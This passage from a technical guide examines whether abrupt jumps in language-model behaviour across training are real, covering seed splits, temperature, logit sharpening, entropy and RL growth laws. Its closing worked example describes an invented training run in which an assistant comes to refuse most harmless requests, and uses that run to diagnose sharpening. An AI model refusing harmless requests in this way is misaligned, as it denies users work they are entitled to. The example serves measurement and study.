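A curve can also jump because one training run succeeds where another fails. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained each model size with 200 random seeds, and at many sizes the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group.

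To check whether exact matching had caused the split, Zhao and colleagues fed each model the correct answer and recorded the loss on every token. They took the highest loss in each answer and averaged these over all problems. The runs still formed two groups on this measure, which changes continuously with the token losses and involves no decoding.

The same thing happened with a pre-trained model. Training a large model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained it further on a mix of news and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mix:

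| Share of MMLU questions in the training mix | Accuracy on MMLU across the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 10% | Near 0% in one group, 25% or more in the other |
| Above 20% | Around or above 25% in every run |

Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so a model with accuracy near zero did not produce valid answers. The split at 10% remained when the researchers used the log-likelihood of the answers instead of accuracy, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group (p < 0.001). In some other settings, groups were visible in log-likelihood but not in accuracy. Training loss formed one smooth group, so the split was specific to the task.

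These groups can turn a gradual trend into an apparent cliff. If the chance of a successful run is 30% at one model size and 60% at the next, then with one independent run per size, there is a 42% chance that the smaller model fails and the larger one succeeds, although the chance of success has only doubled. There is also a 12% chance that the smaller model succeeds and the larger one fails, which would make the larger model seem to have lost the ability.

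In a third experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. On sentences that distinguish the two rules, the accuracies of three-layer models clustered around 70%. Most runs with six layers reached 100%, but some scored 0% because the models consistently applied the word-order rule. The larger models were more consistent within each run, but their accuracy varied more between runs.

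A handful of seeds may not be enough for a temperature sweep. If half of all runs succeed, three runs with different seeds will all succeed or all fail a quarter of the time, and the team will see no sign of two groups. With five seeds, this happens about 6% of the time.

The continuous scores in this study rule out both decoding and exact matching as the cause of the split. They don't show how suddenly an individual run changes, because the researchers varied model size and training data and compared results at the end of training. A run could have reached the successful group through a jump or a gradual climb.

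### Comparing whole output distributions

All these studies started from a particular ability or opinion. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, instead compared everything a model might write at neighbouring values of a control variable. Their main measure is 0 if the two distributions of outputs are identical and 1 if a single output always reveals which side it came from. For a behaviour that either occurs or doesn't, with a rate of a on one side and b on the other, their formula reduces to

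D = (a − b)² / ((a + b)(2 − a − b))

In the opening example, D between steps 400 and 450 is 1 under greedy decoding and about 0.015 at T = 1. A general measure of change is therefore as sensitive to decoding as a behaviour rate is.

The method can also detect changes that have nothing to do with learning during the stretch studied. When Arnold and colleagues used a bare number as the prompt, all the Pythia models they tested showed a jump between 2020 and 2021, probably because Pythia's tokeniser stores most numbers below 2021 as one token and larger ones as two. Mistral and Llama models split numbers differently and had no jump there. Changing the temperature would not remove such a jump, because it comes from how the prompt is tokenised.

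#### Changes that temperature causes by itself

Arnold and colleagues applied the same method with temperature as the control variable. They gave Pythia 70M, a very small model, the start of a sentence and sampled 20,480 ten-token continuations at each temperature they tested, from nearly 0 to 2. The outputs changed fastest near T = 0.02 and T = 0.5. They were almost always the same below T = 0.02, varied but made sense between the two temperatures, and became increasingly random above T = 0.5.

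A near-tie between two tokens could cause a change at such a low temperature. If the runner-up is 0.05 logits behind, its probability is 0.7% at T = 0.01, 7.6% at T = 0.02 and 27% at T = 0.05. The researchers say the upper change may be a gradual crossover, because they saw it even in a simple model that draws words according to their overall frequency. The pattern depended strongly on the prompt, though many prompts showed a change near T = 1, at a much lower temperature, or both.

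At some temperatures near T = 0, lowering the temperature further reduced the average probability of the outputs, as measured with the model at T = 1. This is another effect of applying temperature to one token at a time, since the most probable next token can lead to an improbable text.

The change at T = 0.02 falls between a sweep's rows at T = 0 and T = 0.25, so the two rows can differ greatly at a single checkpoint even if the model did not change during training.

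The change near 0.5 matters for studies of pre-training. An early checkpoint of a large model may write as poorly as a very small model, so its outputs could become random at a temperature where later checkpoints remain coherent. A temperature limit chosen on the finished model may therefore be too high for early checkpoints, so the team should check coherence at every checkpoint.

#### Peaks that vanish at the next checkpoint

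Finally, Arnold and colleagues compared Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, using seven very short prompts such as "I" and "?". They found clear peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Each peak came from a single checkpoint whose outputs differed sharply from those before it, and by the next checkpoint the outputs had nearly returned to where they were. They confirmed this by directly comparing the checkpoints on either side of each outlier.

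A temperature sweep would not expose a single checkpoint with unusual weights. Its teacher-forced log-odds may jump and its sampled outputs may change at every temperature, just as they would in a real transition. The outlier can be recognised only when the model returns to its earlier behaviour, so a sweep needs at least two checkpoints after a jump.

Comparing wider stretches of training reduces the effect of a single outlying checkpoint. Suppose a behaviour has a rate of 100% at one checkpoint and 0% at all the others. D is 1 when that checkpoint is compared with its neighbour, but falls to 0.09 when averages over six checkpoints on each side are compared. A lasting change from 0% to 100% would still give 1. When Arnold and colleagues used this wider comparison, the outliers largely averaged out. A peak remained near step 80,000, at about the time when the weights in one layer were also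 changing quickly, but the researchers leave open whether the two are connected.

The wider comparison also makes it harder to tell exactly when a change happened. A team can use it to decide whether a change lasted, then return to neighbouring checkpoints to find the step. Some peaks also appeared at different points in training for different prompts, which is another reason to plot prompts separately.

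## When does a sweep give the wrong verdict?

A team can measure every curve correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion if it asks about the learning process when its readers care about the product, or if training changed the logits in the same way that a lower temperature does.

### What counts as the model?

In the opening example, the greedy rate jumped from 0% to 100% while the probability of the behaviour rose from 45% to 57%. Whether the model changed suddenly depends on whether "the model" includes the decoding rule.

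One option is to measure the logits, which training changes and decoding does not. Someone who wants to know which data produced a behaviour should therefore look at log-odds, where a rise of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 whether the behaviour is rare or common. But users see outputs, not logits, and a behaviour can stay rare after a large rise in log-odds. A rise from −14 to −7, for example, only takes it from about one output in a million to one in a thousand.

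Another answer is the distribution at T = 1. Pre-training fits these probabilities to the training text, using a loss computed at T = 1. Choosing T = 1 is still partly a convention. The last layer of a typical language model computes each logit as a weighted sum, so doubling that layer's weights doubles every logit. Without any further training, the altered model at T = 1 behaves exactly like the original at T = 0.5.

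The third answer is the system as people use it. If a company's coding assistant decodes greedily, its users go from never seeing the behaviour to always seeing it, even if the log-odds curve is smooth. But this "model" changes whenever an engineer edits a configuration file, so its history is a poor guide to what training did.

A cliff that appears only under greedy decoding is an artifact in a study of learning, but it is real behaviour in a safety assessment of a system that decodes greedily. Log-odds and the T = 1 rate are better evidence of when the behaviour began, while the deployed settings matter most for a release decision. A team should say whether it is reporting on the behaviour's onset or on how the deployed system behaves.

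### Training that acts like a falling temperature

Temperature divides the logits, and training can multiply them. If training multiplies every logit by a factor a, sampling the new checkpoint at temperature T gives the same distribution as sampling the old one at T / a. Here are two prompts, each with two candidate tokens, before and after training multiplies the logits by 6:

| Log-odds before | Rate at T = 1 before | Log-odds after | Rate at T = 1 after |
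|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 62% | +3 | 95% |
| −0.5 | 38% | −3 | 5% |

The greedy outputs stay the same on both prompts. Lowering the old checkpoint's temperature to 0.17 would also have produced the new rates, so a real change in the weights looks like a change in decoding settings. The average log-odds are zero before and after, so a plot of averages would not show the change.

Sharpening of this kind can also make the T = 1 curve steep. In the standard example, the T = 1 curve is 439 steps wide. If training has already multiplied the logits by 5 when the two tokens become equally likely, the curve is only 88 steps wide, even though they become equally likely at the same step as before.

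Token entropy helps to expose this. It measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats, and a certain token gives zero. In the table above, the entropy falls from 0.66 to 0.19 nats on both prompts. A team should plot mean token entropy beside the behaviour rate, using the same supplied text at every checkpoint. The text should include passages unrelated to the behaviour. If entropy drops on all of these passages at the step where the rate jumps, sharpening is a likely cause.

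Entropy also falls when a model learns to predict better, so two further checks are useful. The team can plot each prompt's log-odds at the later checkpoint against its log-odds at the earlier one. With two candidate tokens, pure sharpening gives a straight line through the origin with a slope above 1, while a uniform push towards the behaviour keeps the slope at 1 and shifts the line up. The team can also sample the later checkpoint at higher temperatures. If a single temperature restores the earlier rates on every prompt, sharpening explains the jump.

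#### How much sharpening happens in practice?

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, came close to training by sharpening alone. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a single maths problem without its answer and trained it for ten steps to lower the entropy of its own output. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 29.2 to 51.1. The training contained no information about which answers were right, so the model presumably became more consistent at producing answers it was already likely to give. After about ten steps the scores declined, although entropy kept falling. The reported scores are on the high side, because the researchers chose a training temperature that gave variable results with high peaks.

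Ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent, also sharpens. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three tests of tool use. They gave each model up to 128 attempts per task. For Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, a simulated online shop, the tasks moved towards the extremes:

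| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Lowering the temperature would have much the same effect on a varied set of prompts. The comparison is imperfect because the base models had a helper prompt and a more forgiving tool-calling interface. It also covers only finished models, so it doesn't show whether the sharpening was gradual. But it suggests that sweeps become less informative late in post-training. If a task already has nearly the same result every time, lowering the temperature will change little, and the curves at different temperatures will nearly coincide.

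Two runs can also have matching success curves and very different entropy. Oh and colleagues trained a model to cross a simulated frozen lake, once with a fixed sampling temperature and once with a temperature that depended on how hard each prompt was. Both runs ended with the same validation success. Entropy fell throughout the fixed-temperature run but stayed much higher in the other.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split between a standard training method and a variant that learns only from the worse samples in each group. Both methods gave competitive greedy accuracy, but entropy collapsed under the standard method and ended above its starting level under the variant. On the competition maths problems of AIME 2025, the two models solved 9.2% and 9.5% of problems in one attempt, but 46.7% and 66.7% in 256 attempts. A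 team with only the greedy curves would have had little reason to suspect a difference between the models.

### An entropy jump between two checkpoints

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalize the Temperature*, reversed the process. They took a model that earlier training had left almost deterministic and trained it to match its own output distribution at T = 1.2. This builds the higher temperature into the weights, so the model writes more varied text at T = 1. The target distribution keeps the tokens in the same order of probability and only narrows the gaps between them.

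Entropy rose slowly at first and then jumped between checkpoints 8 and 9. To see what had changed, Yang and colleagues sampled outputs from each checkpoint and compared them with greedy reference texts:

| Checkpoint | Average log-probability per token | First token that differs from greedy text | Edit distance from greedy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.0545 | 61.7 | 0.581 |
| 8 | −0.0613 | 56.8 | 0.591 |
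| 9 | −0.0738 | 50.3 | 0.601 |
| 11 | −0.0774 | 49.7 | 0.605 |

The average log-probability changed more in that one interval than in all eight before it. When it is plotted by position in the text, the traces up to checkpoint 8 lie close together. From checkpoint 9, they fall more steeply starting around token 50, about where the sampled texts now diverge from the greedy ones.

Yang and colleagues suggest that early training narrowed the gaps between the leading tokens without much effect on what the model wrote. Eventually some less likely lines of reasoning became probable enough to be sampled, and each led into text where the model was less certain. The change at token 50 fits this account but doesn't prove it, because each checkpoint was judged on text it had written itself, which makes a change in the weights hard to separate from a change in the text. Scoring the same supplied text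 at checkpoints 8 and 9 would help separate them. If the log-odds on that text moved smoothly, feedback during generation would be the better explanation for the jump.

Truncation may have contributed too. The paper's evaluations used T = 1 and top-p 0.7. If the comparison texts were sampled with the same settings, other continuations would have abruptly become possible wherever the most likely token's probability fell below 70%.

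Accuracy on two benchmarks stayed within its normal variation across the jump, so an onset curve for correct answers would have shown no cliff. A curve for some rare line of reasoning might have shown one at T = 1 but not under greedy decoding. This pattern is the opposite of the usual artifact, and a team that trusts only jumps visible at every temperature would dismiss the cliff.

### Behaviour that training rewards

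In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training samples, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A rewarded behaviour can then feed its own growth. If p is its probability, a simple model is

dp/dt = k p(1 − p)

The equation includes the factor p because training can reward only the samples that show the behaviour, and the factor 1 − p because that is the probability left to gain. Dividing both sides by p(1 − p) turns the left side into the rate of change of the log-odds, so the log-odds rise by k per step and the probability follows an S-curve. Starting from 0.1% with k = 0.01, the probability reaches 5% at step 396, 50% at step 691 and 90% at step 910. The visible rise comes after nearly 400 steps of little change, even though the growth law is the same throughout.

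*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) derives this equation with an extra factor for how strongly the algorithm weights each prompt. The derivation assumes unlimited samples and a model that can move probability freely between answers. The factor is constant for some algorithms, which gives the S-curve above, but not for GRPO, a popular algorithm that divides each sample's reward advantage by the spread of rewards in its group.

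Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, instead treat the logit as the thing training adjusts and get a different law for the same algorithm. The two approaches disagree about when the log-odds move fastest:

| Assumption about training | Growth of p is proportional to | Speed of log-odds at p = 0.1%, compared with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability moves freely, constant weight | p(1 − p) | the same |
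| Probability moves freely, GRPO | (p(1 − p))^0.5 | 16 times as fast |
| Logit updates, GRPO | (p(1 − p))^1.5 | one sixteenth |
| Logit updates, rewards not rescaled | (p(1 − p))^2 | 1/250 |

Real networks share weights between prompts and are trained with more elaborate optimisers, so none of these laws should hold exactly. They still suggest that gradual training can produce curves other than a straight log-odds line.

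In the third row, p starts at 0.1% and reaches 50% at step 600. The rate is 0.4% at step 300, 3% at step 500, 10% at step 550 and 90% at step 650. Between steps 550 and 600 the log-odds rise by 2.2, about seven times the typical rise over 50 steps. Under the decision rule suggested earlier, any ratio above 5 counts as a jump, so this rise would count as one even though the run followed a single smooth equation throughout. Rad and colleagues' solution provides a useful check, because in it (2p − 1) / √(p(1 − p)) rises in a straight line. If either this quantity or the log-odds rises steadily through the supposed jump, the evidence for a sudden change is weak.

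Chance matters most at the start of training. If the behaviour has a probability of 0.1% and each prompt gets 16 samples, 98% of groups contain no instance of it, and GRPO learns nothing from a group whose samples all fail. A few lucky samples could therefore make the rise come earlier in one run than in another. Rad and colleagues point out that a behaviour with a starting probability of exactly zero can never grow. Truncated sampling during training sets some probabilities to exactly zero, which softmax alone does not do.

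The choice of control variable can also give a false impression of abrupt change. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems, using a checker to which they had deliberately added errors. Accuracy rose when the checker approved correct solutions more often than incorrect ones, and fell when the reverse was true. After long enough training, a plot of final accuracy against the checker's error rate would have a cliff where the two approval rates are equal. The cliff would appear at every temperature, even if accuracy had changed gradually in each run.

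### Training temperature and evaluation temperature

The sampling temperature used in reinforcement learning also affects what the model learns. Suppose a rewarded behaviour depends on one token with one rival and has a probability of 1% at T = 1. At a training temperature of 0.6, it appears in only 0.05% of samples. The chance that a group of 16 samples contains at least one instance is 0.8% at T = 0.6, 15% at T = 1 and 29% at T = 1.2. The cooler run has far fewer instances to reward, so the behaviour will probably appear later in training.

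Yao and colleagues' analysis of probability mass supports this reasoning. They show that the expected change in a token's logit is proportional to the token's current probability, so a rare token's logit barely changes even if that token would earn the highest reward. In their simplest example, a common token with a decent reward becomes more probable first. The rare, better token rises quickly only after the common one has levelled out, and then displaces it. But they trained only at T = 1 and tested at T = 0.6, so they didn't measure the effect of training temperature.

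*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) did vary it. The starting model was tested at different temperatures, and three further models came from reinforcement learning at different temperatures, with 0.6 as the default for testing:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, tested at 0.6 | 62.0% | 48.4% |
| Starting model, tested at 1.0 | 61.2% | 45.4% |
| Trained at 0.6 | 64.6% | 52.4% |
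| Trained at 0.85 | 67.6% | 56.8% |
| Trained at 1.0 | 65.3% | 56.7% |

On AIME 2025, the lower temperature raised the score by 3 points when used in testing and lowered it by more than 4 points when used in training. The difference between 0.6 and 1.0 on AIME 2024 is small enough to be noise, and we can't tell from any of these figures how much a second training run would vary. Still, training temperature and testing temperature aren't interchangeable.

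Oh and colleagues offer stronger evidence because they averaged five runs. Their method raises the training temperature on prompts the model keeps failing and lowers it on prompts the model has mastered. They turn it off for testing. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the method raised the single-attempt success rate from 46.5% to 61.1% with PPO, another common algorithm.

No simple formula corrects for these effects. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), entropy during training at temperature 0.6 either started very low or fell close to zero within about 100 steps, while training at 1.0 gave a better signal early on. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) reports that a higher temperature doesn't prevent entropy collapse, because high-temperature samples raise entropy when training rewards them and lower it when training penalises them.

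An evaluation sweep can't remove the effects of training temperature, because every checkpoint already carries them. To separate them from those of evaluation temperature, a team has to train at two or more temperatures and sweep each run. Each sweep should also include the temperature used in training. If a model learned from samples at T = 0.6, its outputs at T = 1 come from a distribution that the checker never scored.

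### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a team trains an assistant by reinforcement learning and measures how often it refuses harmless requests. "Sorry" opens every refusal and competes with 20 equally likely helpful openings. In this invented run, the greedy rate rises to 80% around step 200 and stays there, while the sampled rates jump much later:

| Temperature | Refusals at step 400 | Refusals at step 450 |
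|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 80% |
| 1 | 10% | 71% |

The team knows that greedy decoding creates false cliffs, so it dismisses the rise at step 200. Both sampled curves jump between steps 400 and 450, so the team concludes that the model learned to refuse there and starts searching the training data from those 50 steps.

However, the log-odds of a refusal did not rise on every prompt. They went from −2 to +2 on 80% of prompts but fell from −4 to −8 on the rest. If training had taught the model to refuse more in general, the log-odds should have risen in both groups. The lead of "Sorry" over any single helpful opening went from 1 to 5 in the first group and from −1 to −5 in the second, so training had multiplied the gaps by 5.

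Mean entropy on unrelated encyclopaedia text also drops between the same checkpoints. When the team samples the step-450 checkpoint at T = 5, the refusal rate returns to 10%, so the jump came from sharpening.

The team then repeats the training with a second seed. The repeat matters because Gao and colleagues found that average scores could differ by a factor of two between seeds with identical settings. In the new run, the greedy curve again rises around step 200, but entropy drops and the sampled rates jump at step 700. "Sorry" became the most likely opening at about the same time in both runs, but sharpening made this show up in the sampled rates at different times.

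The search for a cause should therefore cover the data before step 200 and whatever sharpened the distribution later. At T = 1, the first model still refused seven times as often at step 450 as at step 400, so a safety assessment should include that jump, even though those steps are the wrong place to look for what taught the model to refuse.
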